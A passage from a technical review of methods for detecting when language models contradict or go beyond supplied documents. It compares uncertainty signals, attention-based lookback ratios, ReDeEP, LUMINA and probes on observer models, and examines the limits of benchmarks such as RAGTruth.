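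Pooling datasets can also make a detector look better. Mistral-7B's RAUQ scores were higher on SQuAD-v2's unanswerable questions than on its answerable ones, and higher still on questions about nonexistent things. But within the unanswerable set, the scores separated good responses from bad ones less clearly. A detector can therefore gain AUROC on a pooled test by distinguishing between datasets. With all the datasets combined, the best listed version of RAUQ beat semantic entropy by 0.003 to 0.045, depending on the model.

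### Does conflict make a model less certain?

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) measured how a misleading passage changes a model's uncertainty. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions and had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible passages that pointed to wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9b (an Arabic-centred model) answered every question 15 times each with no passage, a correct passage and a misleading passage.

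They calculated uncertainty from the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. If the K highest scores are a₁, a₂, …, the uncertainty is

K ÷ [(a₁ + 1) + (a₂ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)],

so higher scores mean less uncertainty. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen must name the president of the United States. With no passage, its top score is 30.62, for "Joe". After a false sentence saying that Oliver Trump won the 2024 election, its top score is 45.28, for "Ol", the beginning of "Oliver". If we apply the formula to the five scores given for each prompt, the uncertainty falls from 0.045 to 0.033.

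The same thing happened more widely when the researchers selected questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong when given a misleading passage. Uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models, although the change was modest for Fanar. It should have risen if the conflict between memory and passage had caused doubt. One weakness of the measure is that it depends on the absolute size of the scores, so adding 10 to every score would lower the uncertainty without changing the output probabilities.

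These wrong answers presumably came from the misleading passages, which would make them faithful to the document. The experiment therefore shows that a conflict doesn't always raise doubt when the model follows the document. It doesn't show what happens when the model rejects the document, because the analysis leaves out questions on which the model kept its original answer. Xie and colleagues' result for Llama2-7B has the same limitation, since the model's confident answers also came from false passages. Zhou and colleagues also found that hidden-state probes usually predicted wrong answers better than token probability did, but they compared the two without any passages.

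Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, studied a model that did reject its context. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to memorise a random five-digit code for each of 1,600 invented entities, so they knew exactly what its memory contained. The training used 53 ways of asking for a code, which made the memories work across many phrasings. They then tested the model with prompts that supplied a different code. The entropy here is measured in bits, over the possible digits:

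| Entity | Code in the prompt | Mean entropy | Answers counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | None | 0.000 | 100% |
| Memorised | Conflicts with memory | 0.111 | 32% |
| Never learned | None | 0.382 | 0% |
| Never learned | The only code available | 0.486 | 0% |

For memorised entities, the study counts the memorised code as correct even when the prompt gives a different one, whereas a faithfulness test would count the prompt's code as correct. But after this training the model had stopped taking codes from the prompt, so essentially all of its answers in the second row were unfaithful, including the 32% that the study counts as correct.

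The answers in the last row were also unfaithful, because the model failed to repeat the only code it had. Their mean entropy was more than four times as high as in the second row. In this experiment, entropy depended mainly on whether the model had a relevant memory, and it was not a consistent sign that the model was ignoring the prompt.

Conflict raises mean entropy from 0.000 to 0.111, so Liang and colleagues' claim that it does not raise entropy is slightly too strong. The higher value is still low, about what a 98.5% to 1.5% split would give. Many of the answers included in that mean were garbled. The model got the first digit of the memorised code right about 77% of the time, but its accuracy fell almost to chance by the fifth digit while entropy stayed flat.

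The training was also extreme, as it included no examples of reading a code from the prompt, and few real models ignore their context so completely. When the researchers trained on a single phrasing, the model never gave the memorised code when the prompt contained a different one. It gave the prompt's code in 40.5% to 99.5% of cases, depending on which parts of the model they had trained. The study therefore shows that a model can confidently contradict its prompt, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary models do.

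Entropy also misses confident errors when no document is involved. *Semantic Energy (2025)* reports that in some datasets, when all the sampled answers had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. In *The Confidence Manifold (2026)*, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, while probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. If probes can detect some confident errors that entropy misses, the symmetry of entropy can't explain why a probe would miss contradictions.

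### Why might a trained probe miss them?

A probe reads the hidden state, which could in principle represent both the answer and the document's position on it. The probe's failure to detect contradictions has several possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

One possible reason is that the training labels mark whether an answer is true, not whether it matches the document. Labels based on a web search, like those of Obeso and colleagues, train a probe to accept 1998 if the web supports it, even when the filing gives 2001. But this explains only the cases where the model's answer is true and contradicts the document. If the model answers 2004, which is false and also contradicts the filing, a probe for falsehood could still catch it.

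Closed-book training may also leave a probe unable to take a document into account. Suppose that one component of the hidden state, z, shows whether the document supports the answer. In closed-book training there is no document, so z might have the same value in every example. A linear probe then can't learn how to weight z, because it can offset the effect of any weight by changing its constant b. If training penalises large weights, the weight on z will tend towards zero, and the probe would ignore z even when a document is present.

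Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect Falcon-7B's wrong answers to trivia questions. They then tested whether the same probes could detect which kind of passage the model had read in NQ-Swap, where each question comes with either the original passage or one with a swapped name. A probe on the model's output scores had an AUROC of 0.655 on trivia but only 0.517 on NQ-Swap. Probes on the internal layers also stayed near chance on NQ-Swap, with occasional peaks of about 0.55.

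In the reverse test, on LLaMA-3-8B, probes trained to recognise conflicting passages in NQ-Swap were close to chance at detecting hallucinated answers in other datasets. Their accuracy dropped in layers 15 to 25, where they had been better at detecting conflicts.

The test does not directly measure how well a signal detects contradictions, because its labels describe the passage rather than the answer. If the passage gives 2001 and Falcon answers 2001, the answer is faithful but the label is still "conflict". If Falcon always followed its passages, there would be no contradictions to find, so even a perfect detector of contradictions would score 0.5.

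The result is more informative about false answers. When Falcon follows a swapped passage, its answer is usually false, so a probe for false answers should flag it. The near-chance scores suggest the probes learned something specific to questions without documents. But the original trivia probe was weak, and Laraspata and colleagues tested only one model in each direction.

Other studies suggest that probes trained without documents sometimes respond to context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed supporting or contradicting sentences before a statement and measured how the output of truth probes changed. The probes generally responded to this context. Moving the hidden state of a premise along the "truth" direction also affected where the model placed the conclusion along it, so the direction seems to play a part in how the model draws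 inferences from context. Such a probe might mark "Google was founded in 1998" as false after a filing that says 2001, and so catch the contradiction even though a web search would confirm the statement. However, context that should have made no difference often changed the probes' output too, which could cause false alarms.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on short statements about subjects such as cities and inventors, and report that the probes also work on answers grounded in a supplied text. This is evidence that closed-book training doesn't always prevent a probe from using a document. But if the supplied text is accurate, an answer it supports is also true, so the result doesn't show whether the probes detect truth or agreement with the text.

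The choice of model may explain some of the disagreement. Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low standard. The result is still a reason not to assume that Falcon-7B's failure would recur in a much stronger model.

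Another possible explanation is that recalling a well-known fact looks the same inside the model whether or not a document contradicts it. This is an inference from Cheang and colleagues, who found that wrong answers based on strong associations produce much the same internal pattern as correct ones, but did not test models with documents. If the pattern persists when a document is present, a model that recalls 1998 will show few signs of doubt even if the filing gives 2001.

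Contradictions may also be concentrated among the facts a model knows best. Wu, Wu and Zou report that a model is more likely to keep its own answer over an incorrect retrieved passage when it gave that answer a high probability before seeing the passage. Contradictions from memory would then tend to occur where doubt is lowest, and a doubt signal could even score below 0.5 on them.

Liang and colleagues' hidden-state measurements partly support this explanation. They averaged the hidden states for each memorised entity and measured the distance from a new state to the nearest average. This distance was shorter for memorised entities than for unlearned ones and separated the two groups perfectly. In conflict cases, the nearest average belonged to the entity in the question 96% of the time, so the hidden state still matched a familiar entity. But no measure taken at the first digit, including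 this distance, had an AUROC above 0.75 for predicting whether the model would give the memorised code.

In the same measurements, the average distance was 22 for ordinary recall, 102 for conflicts and 133 for unlearned entities. So a hidden state can be clearly unusual when the prompt disagrees with memory, even if it doesn't yet show which code the model will give. Part of the difference may come from the extra text in the prompt rather than the conflict, since distance was measured from averages over prompts that contained no code.

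Finally, the model may never compute whether its answer contradicts the document. For the model to write 1998, 1998 only has to score higher than 2001. This doesn't require comparing the finished answer with the filing, so there may be no sign of a contradiction for a probe to find. The comparison might happen only when a model reads the answer afterwards, as observer models do.

Zhao and colleagues' conflict probe is partial evidence against this explanation, because it worked before Llama3-8B began its answer. But the probe may have been detecting clumsy edits rather than conflicts. Even if it did detect conflicts, its signal would also appear when the model goes on to answer faithfully.

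Researchers could tell some of these explanations apart by training a probe on answers written with documents present, using both true and false documents and labeling each answer by whether its document supports it. If the probe caught contradictions on new topics, the earlier failures would probably be due to labels or training data. If it failed but the same model could spot the contradictions when rereading the answers, then more likely the model does not compare its answer with the document while writing.

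## Can signals of context use detect the departure?

If a filing dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model answers 1998, the model probably drew little on the filing, however sure it was of its answer. Context-use signals try to detect this directly by measuring how much the model draws on the supplied text while it writes. The attention-based variants of RAUQ do this in a simple way. Some context-use signals also estimate how much the model's memory contributes.

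### Attention to the document

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector that uses nothing but attention weights. For each attention head and each token the model writes, it computes

lookback ratio = C ÷ (C + N),

where C is the head's average attention weight per token of the context and N is its average weight per token of the answer so far. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a 300-token document and 40% to the 20 answer tokens already written. Then C is 0.002, N is 0.02 and the ratio is 0.09. If the head gives the document 95% of its attention instead, the ratio is 0.56.

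Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. The detector averages each ratio over a stretch of text, and a linear classifier uses the averages to predict whether the document supports that stretch. To train the classifier, Chuang and colleagues had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported stretches in its output. On a sample of 70 summaries, people agreed with GPT-4o 97% of the time.

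They compared the ratios with a classifier trained on the same labels but using hidden states. These are the AUROC results, with hidden states from layer 28:

| Training and test material | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only, marked stretches | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Questions, then summaries, marked stretches | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Summaries, then questions, marked stretches | 0.82 | 0.85 |
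| Questions only, eight-token windows | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Questions, then summaries, eight-token windows | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Summaries, then questions, eight-token windows | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The marked stretches make the task easier because GPT-4o has already found where each error begins and ends. A product has no such marks, so the fixed windows are more realistic. With fixed windows, the ratios score only 0.66 on a new task, which is still better than hidden states. Chuang and colleagues describe the ratios as consistently better on new tasks, but hidden states did slightly better in one of the comparisons with marked stretches.

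For some heads, the classifier learned to treat more attention to the answer, rather than to the document, as evidence that the text was supported. Chuang and colleagues guess that these heads help keep an answer consistent with itself. In the test that moved from questions to summaries, using only the 100 heads where attention to the document was the strongest evidence of support gave a score of 0.75. Using only the 100 where attention to the answer was the strongest evidence gave 0.74, and using all the heads gave 0.85.

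The ratio also depends on the answer's length, even when the head's reliance on the document stays the same. If the head in the example keeps its 60–40 split while the answer grows from 20 to 100 tokens, N falls to 0.004 and the ratio rises from 0.09 to 0.33. The classifier may therefore learn partly from each stretch's position in the answer. Position could well help it, since Niu and colleagues found that errors in RAGTruth's answers and summaries cluster towards the end. A baseline given only the position of each stretch would show how much this matters.

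The detector can also guide a model's writing. When Llama-2-7B sampled eight continuations at a time and kept the one with the best detector score, its share of faithful summaries on a second news dataset rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. *LEMON* (2026), a method for spotting misbehaviour in new models from their attention maps, still uses the ratios.

### Probes trained on agreement with a source

The hidden-state classifier in that comparison did about as well as the ratios on marked stretches of text, although probes trained on closed-book errors have often done badly when the model is given a document. The labels may explain the difference, because Chuang and colleagues labelled each stretch by whether the document supports it rather than whether it is true.

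CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, had already trained probes on labels of this kind. Llama-2-13B summarised news articles, continued conversations using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest spans of each response that would have to change for it to agree with its source. As in RAGTruth, an unsupported addition counted as a hallucination even if it was true.

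Their main probe forms a weighted average of the hidden states for all the response tokens so far, learns the weights in training, and applies a linear classifier to the result. An ensemble combines probes from every layer. CH-Wang and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are bad) with recall (the share of bad responses that the detector flags):

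F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how common errors are. In the conversations 70% of responses contained one, so flagging everything would give a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. The useful comparison is therefore with random flagging:

| Method | News summaries | Conversations | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
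| Token probability | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Expert annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble of probes | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Token probability helps with news summaries but hardly at all with the other two tasks. The probes do much better on all three, so the hidden states must carry some information about agreement with the source, and a probe trained on the right label can extract it. The baselines do not include a probe trained on the truth of the same responses, so this isn't a controlled test of the label's effect.

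Even with the right label, the probes detected additions more easily than contradictions at every layer on news summaries with planted errors. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that an addition reflects a failure to find the information in the source, while a contradiction may reflect a misreading of it. Additions were also 1.8 times as common in their data.

Planted errors were a poor substitute for natural ones. For the news task, the researchers used summaries that people had edited to introduce mistakes. For the other tasks, they kept a good response and altered its source. Probes trained and tested on planted errors scored 0.86 on news, 0.95 on conversations and 0.99 on restaurants. When the same probes were tested on the model's own errors, their scores fell to 0.66, 0.83 and 0.71, the last of which is no better than random flagging. A probe trained on natural errors in news summaries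 scored 0.17 on planted ones. These gaps may be partly because people rather than the model wrote the texts in the planted sets.

The probes also failed to transfer from one task to another. CH-Wang and colleagues say that training on a wider mix of tasks might fix this, but that a consistent signal of hallucination may not exist.

### ReDeEP's two scores

Those probes learn whatever separates good responses from bad. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) instead specify two things to measure: how much the model uses the context and how much its memory adds. They developed the method on RAGTruth, which has three tasks: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarising news articles, and data-to-text writing, in which models describe a restaurant or bar from labelled data fields in JSON format and up to three customer reviews.

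Data-to-text is by far the most error-prone of the three tasks. Niu and colleagues' annotators found errors in 68.6% of its responses, compared with 29.1% for question answering and about 30% for summaries. Empty fields caused some of these errors. For example, some models wrote that there was no outdoor seating when that field was blank, and the annotators counted this as a hallucination.

ReDeEP scores a response in three steps:

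1. The external context score measures use of the document. For each token of the response, an attention head's most-attended 10% of context tokens are the ones that count. ReDeEP averages their final-layer hidden states into one vector e and computes its cosine similarity with the response token's own final hidden state x, which is e·x divided by the product of their lengths. A high value means that the token resembles the text the head attended to.
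2. The parametric knowledge score measures use of memory. ReDeEP converts the hidden state into token probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward layer, and measures how much they changed. The reasoning is that feed-forward layers store facts, so a large change suggests that the layer has added remembered information.
3. A weighted sum combines the two. With P for the knowledge scores of selected feed-forward layers and E for the context scores of selected copying heads, a token's hallucination score is

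   H = α ΣP − β ΣE,

   and the response's score is the average over its tokens.

A second version compares whole passages instead of tokens, using a separate text-embedding model for the similarity.

The change in step 2 is a Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the probabilities before and after the layer, and m is their average, it equals

½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m).

Suppose the document gives the year as 2001, but the model remembers 1998. If a layer lowers the probability of 2001 from 0.7 to 0.3 and raises that of 1998 from 0.3 to 0.7, the divergence is 0.08. If another layer makes the reverse change, towards the document, the divergence is also 0.08. So the knowledge score measures how far a layer moved the prediction, but not whether it moved towards memory.

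On average, the scores did behave as the theory predicts. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher context score on good responses than on hallucinated ones, and the later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores on hallucinated ones. To test for a causal link, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of good responses much more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and layers did.

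This shows that these components matter for writing a supported response, but it is weaker evidence about how ordinary errors arise, because a tenfold increase is far outside a layer's normal range. A gentler version strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward layers only when a token's hallucination score is high. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 on Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth responses, and its passage version had 0.75. A semantic entropy probe scored 0.71 and SAPLMA 0.70. On Llama-2-13B's responses, ReDeEP scored 0.82.

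### How much of the score comes from the task?

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) compared ReDeEP with a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. The rule ignores whether a response agrees with its source, yet its AUROC on Llama-2-7B's responses was 0.71, close to ReDeEP's 0.73.

The rule gets this score because error rates differ between tasks. The test set has 150 responses for each task, and the published rates imply errors in 123 of the data-to-text responses, 52 of the answers and 51 of the summaries. The rule flags all 150 data-to-text responses, so it catches 123 of 226 bad responses (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of 224 good ones (12.1%). For a detector with only yes-or-no output, counting ties as half, the AUROC is (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) ÷ 2 = 0.71.

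Scoring ReDeEP on one task at a time removes this advantage:

| Model | Task-type rule | ReDeEP, pooled | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

(Dubanowska and colleagues report the rule's score for Llama-2-7B. The other two come from the same arithmetic, with error counts worked out from the published results.)

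For all three models, the pooled score is higher than the score on any single task and only 0.01 or 0.02 above the rule's score. The data-to-text score of 0.40 is below the 0.50 expected from guessing, possibly by chance, because only 27 of those responses are free of errors. With so few, a useless detector's score would typically differ from 0.50 by about 0.06. The question answering results are more informative and suggest a weak but real signal.

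Other detectors can use the same shortcut. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer could identify the data-to-text prompts perfectly, presumably because they contain JSON, so any probe trained on the pooled data can learn to recognise the task. Plain linear probes trained and tested separately on each task scored 0.69 on question answering, 0.66 on data-to-text and 0.64 on summaries, all better than ReDeEP on the same model. These scores come from the best-performing layer, so they may be slightly too high.

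ReDeEP's settings also transfer badly to other data. Sun and colleagues chose the number of heads and layers, and the weight on each score, separately for every model and dataset. For the token version on Llama-3-8B, they used three heads and 30 layers on RAGTruth but one head and one layer on Dolly, a collection of summarisation, question-answering and extraction tasks with accurate documents. Dubanowska and colleagues found that the AUROC on Dolly fell from 0.62 with the Dolly settings to 0.50 with the RAGTruth settings.

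When they transferred detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, ReDeEP scored 0.52, a linear probe 0.51 and SAPLMA 0.55. Probes transferred between tasks within RAGTruth scored 0.45 to 0.65. The task-type objection doesn't apply to CH-Wang and colleagues' high scores, because they trained and tested their probes within each task, but those probes also transferred poorly to new tasks.

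Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules and linear probes, tuning it on one dataset and testing it on another, and checking whether it can locate the error within the answer. They also suggest looking for narrower failures instead of trying to build a general hallucination detector.

### Do later methods answer the criticism?

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps ReDeEP's structure but computes both scores with semantic entropy probes. The knowledge score, for example, becomes the absolute difference between the semantic entropy a probe predicts before and after a feed-forward layer. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3–10% over ReDeEP. An overall gain doesn't answer the objection about task type, and the method also has a known limitation of semantic entropy, which doesn't show which answer the model has settled on.

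*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang et al., 2025) avoids the mixture of tasks by using only questions about companies' financial reports. It computes ReDeEP's scores for every head and layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and trains a classifier on them. An automatic detector labelled the training data, and two language models checked the labels. The classifier's F1 was 74.7% on Qwen's own answers and 75.4% on answers by GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5, reading the same documents and answers, scored 84.4% and 76.9%. About 36% of the answers the classifier flagged were good.

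This is encouraging for such a small model, which scored only 31.5% and 44.8% when asked directly whether an answer was faithful. But the classifier was tested on only one dataset, so we don't know whether it would work on another. ReDeEP also found that in Llama-2-7B, the heads whose context scores tracked hallucination tended to be copying heads. Tan and colleagues found no such link in Qwen3-0.6B, so they used all the heads.

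The results for GPT-4.1 mini also cast doubt on what the scores measure. Qwen did not write those answers, so its hidden states can't record whether GPT-4.1 mini drew on the document or on memory. Similarly, CH-Wang and colleagues' probes worked about equally well on the hidden states of a 7-billion-weight or 70-billion-weight model reading the 13-billion-weight model's responses. Like Obeso and colleagues' probes, the detector must be using the reading model's representation of the text.

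*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) comes closest to answering the criticism. It measures use of the document by swapping it for an unrelated one and comparing the model's next-token probabilities, with the response so far held fixed. A large difference means the document mattered. It measures use of memory by converting the hidden state at every layer into token probabilities and checking how late the final prediction emerges. The two measures get equal weight, and the method doesn't require choosing heads or layers.

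On pooled RAGTruth data, LUMINA scored 0.76 for Llama-2-7B, 0.86 for Llama-2-13B and 0.74 for Llama-3-8B, which is 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02 above the task-type rule. Some of that margin may also come from the task. To validate their measures, Yeh and colleagues confirmed that data-to-text writing shows more use of memory than summarisation does. This is reasonable evidence that the measure works as intended, but it also means that LUMINA tends to give higher hallucination scores to the task with the most errors.

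The second dataset, HalluRAG, contains only question answering, so the task-type rule would be useless there. With the same equal weighting, LUMINA scored between 0.92 and 0.99 across three models, compared with 0.68 to 0.79 for ReDeEP. These results are good, but the reported precision and recall imply only 79 test answers per model, of which 20, 12 and 10 were bad, and the 0.99 comes from the model with 10 bad answers. Entropy averaged over the length of the answer also did well on HalluRAG, at 0.91, 0.78 and 0.92, so a doubt signal often works on this dataset too.

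In Yeh and colleagues' tests on RAGTruth, the same entropy measure scored 0.70 and 0.77 for the two Llama-2 models. Sun and colleagues had reported 0.59 for both. Their paper gives the two models identical results, to four decimal places, for this method and three others, which looks like a copying error. ReDeEP's lead over doubt signals was therefore probably smaller than it first appeared.

Yeh and colleagues' analysis of LUMINA's mistakes is also relevant to contradictions. They had GPT-5 classify 50 hallucinated responses that LUMINA had missed, and 64% were summaries that scored low overall because most of their content was well supported. Averaging over tokens can hide a short error. If supported tokens score −0.2 and the tokens of a false claim score 0.6, a 100-token summary with a four-token error averages −0.17, close to the −0.20 of a summary with no errors. Yeh and colleagues recommend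 evaluating each task separately, although their own RAGTruth results are pooled.

*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests on a wider range of material than earlier work. It adds two question-answering collections to RAGTruth, one that requires combining several Wikipedia articles and one drawn from car manuals. A detector can't raise its score on either collection by recognising the task, since both contain only question answering. However, ReDeEP failed when it was tuned on one dataset and tested on another, and testing on several datasets doesn't by itself check for that failure.

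### Copying the wrong date from the right document

Even a perfect measure of context use would miss some contradictions. In the earlier example, a model takes 2004, the year Google went public, from a filing and gives it as the founding year. The signals should look as they normally do for a faithful answer. The model has attended to the filing, so its lookback ratios should be high. ReDeEP's context score should also be high, because the token "2004" matches text that the copying heads attended to. With an unrelated document in place of the filing, the model would probably have answered 1998 from memory, so LUMINA's swap would show that the filing had a large effect.

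The document swap shows the problem most clearly. In each of these cases the model remembers 1998:

| Document | Answer | Answer after the swap | Did the document matter? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded 2001 | 2001 | 1998 | Yes | Yes |
| Founded 2001 | 1998 | 1998 | No | No |
| Founded 1998, public 2004 | 2004 | 1998 | Yes | No |
| Founded 1998, public 2004 | 1998 | 1998 | No | Yes |

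In the first two rows, which are the artificial conflicts that researchers usually study, the answer is faithful exactly when the document affected it. In the third row, the swap makes an unfaithful answer look well supported. In the fourth, it makes a faithful answer look suspect, because the model would have given the same answer anyway. Real models spread their probability over several answers, so the contrast would be less sharp, but a better measurement of context use wouldn't remove it.

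Mistakes like the one in the third row occur in natural responses. In one of CH-Wang and colleagues' examples, an article reports that forecasters had lowered an earlier prediction to between six and nine hurricanes, but the summary gives "six to 11". The 11 may well come from the earlier forecast. Similarly, the ultrasound answer in RAGTruth gives the wrong range of weeks for the best pictures.

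Sun and colleagues tried to measure how often a model attends to the relevant passage when it hallucinates. They took hallucinated spans from Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth responses, found the passage that received the most attention while the model generated each one, and asked GPT-4o whether that passage exposed the conflict. GPT-4o judged that it did in 77.5% of cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model usually attends to the right information, but that this information is lost before the model generates its text.

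"Loses" may be the wrong word for the ultrasound answer, where the model kept a range from the right sentence but attached it to the wrong claim. Comparing passages by similarity would not help much, because the faulty sentence shares nearly all its words with the source. To catch the error, a detector has to find which range the source gives for the best pictures and check the answer against it.

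## Is it easier to check a finished answer against its document?

A model can give 1998 as Google's founding year without comparing that answer with a filing that gives the year as 2001. A checker receives the filing together with the complete sentence "Google was founded in 1998". It only has to decide whether the filing supports the sentence, and it doesn't need to recall anything about Google to do so.

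Checking can also catch a mistake that measures of context use miss. For example, a model might copy 2004, the year Google went public, from the filing and give it as the founding year. A checker can find the founding year in the filing and compare it with the answer. But most checkers are also language models, with their own memorized facts and weaknesses.

### Probing a model that only reads

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tested whether a contradiction is detectable in a model's hidden states as it reads. An observer model reads a document followed by a finished answer, without generating any text. A linear probe then uses the observer's hidden state at the last token of the final sentence, which is usually a full stop.

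They tested it on two sets of 1,000 news examples and on ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories that they made with language models. The first sentence of each story states a fact, such as that Jack has been bald for ten years. The last sentence is either consistent with that fact or contradicts it, for example by saying that Jack goes for a haircut.

The probe had F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on the news sets, but these are weak evidence of how well it detects contradictions. Although O'Neill and colleagues describe their subject as output that conflicts with its source, they made the news errors by asking a model for a detail that nobody could infer from the article. Most of those errors are therefore additions, in the terms used here.

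ContraTales tests contradictions directly. On this test, the probe's F1 was 0.75 with the 9-billion-weight Gemma-2 as observer and 0.84 with the 27-billion-weight version. If half the endings are contradictions, flagging every story would score 0.67. A measure of word overlap scored 0.66, and lookback ratios 0.48. The probe therefore detects something that these simpler methods miss, though it is far from reliable.

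The result is useful because the characters are invented. A model can't have learned from training whether Jack is bald, so a probe for truth about the world would have nothing to detect. But a language model wrote both the consistent and the contradictory endings, so their wording might still differ in ways the probe can detect. Testing the probe on stories with the first sentence removed would show how much it relies on those differences. Wording might also help explain why further training on 1,000 consistent stories raised the smaller observer's score from 0.75 to 0.89. The observer may have become better at detecting contradictions, or just more familiar with the style of consistent endings.

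The probe's direction also seems to track repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million passages of ordinary text, passages full of repeated phrases and quotations got the lowest scores, meaning the least sign of hallucination. They then added multiples of the direction to Gemma-2-2B's hidden state as it began to summarise articles. With a large positive multiple, GPT-4.1 judged 86% of the summaries hallucinated, and fewer than 5% were repetitive. With a large negative multiple, those figures were 35% and 84%. A probe that partly measures novelty should detect additions more easily than contradictions, because contradictions often reuse the document's words.

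O'Neill and colleagues call the direction transferable, but they tested transfer only between the two news sets, which they built with the same prompts.

### Natural errors from six models

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, used answers that models had actually written, with the human labels from RAGTruth. Their method has three steps:

1. The observer reads the retrieved passages, the question and the response in one pass.
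2. The software averages the hidden states of the response's tokens at a layer near the middle of the observer.
3. It compresses that average to 512 numbers, and a linear classifier turns them into a probability that the response contains something unsupported.

They trained the probe on 15,090 responses and tested it on 2,700 others, using four observers with 3 to 14 billion weights. The AUROC over all tasks together was 0.879–0.894. A detector can raise its pooled score on RAGTruth by recognising the task, so the results for each task matter more. These were 0.858–0.870 for question answering, 0.861–0.880 for data-to-text writing and 0.770–0.838 for summaries. All are well above ReDeEP's scores on the same tasks, but the probe learned from thousands of labels and ReDeEP did not.

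The probe worked on responses from all six of the models in RAGTruth. These results use the largest observer:

| Model that wrote the response | Responses with errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |

All six models also supplied training examples. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one model's examples out of training, the detector's performance fell by at most about 0.02. That supports their claim that the detector doesn't depend on which model wrote the text, at least among models from 2023.

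Some of the probe's score may still come from shortcuts. The researchers break the results down by task and by writing model, but not by both at once. A probe could score higher within question answering by recognising GPT-4's style, because GPT-4 makes few errors, and within GPT-4's responses by recognising data-to-text writing. It could also use response length, which alone has an AUROC of 0.712 on question answering but is useless on the other two tasks. Comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's overall score from 0.894 to 0.881, so length can't explain most of the score.

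The probe's results were uneven on HaluEval, which it wasn't trained on. It scored 0.837–0.943 on question answering, 0.682–0.804 on dialogue and 0.643–0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth has no dialogue, which may explain the dialogue scores, but it does have summaries, so learning to check summaries in one dataset evidently doesn't prepare a probe for all summaries.

Nobody has tested the probe on long documents. The software accepts up to 4,096 tokens, and the longest RAGTruth input uses about two-thirds of that. The software cuts longer inputs from the end, where the answer is, so with a long enough document the observer's input would contain none of the answer.

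### Do these models represent contradictions?

Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on up to 428,619 closed-book answers, labelled by whether they matched a reference answer. On RAGTruth, these probes scored 0.642–0.723, well below the probes trained on 15,090 responses with documents. The two sets of probes differed in other ways, including the layer and the compression step, but removing the largest of those differences still left a gap of 0.080 to 0.208. This fits the earlier suggestion that closed-book training prepares a probe poorly for responses with documents. The comparison can't show whether the labels or the missing documents caused the gap, because both changed together.

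Rathmayr and colleagues then asked each observer directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. The best result was 0.728, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418, worse than guessing. Every probe scored at least 0.166 higher than its own observer's verdict, and they conclude that the hidden state contains information that the verdict doesn't reflect.

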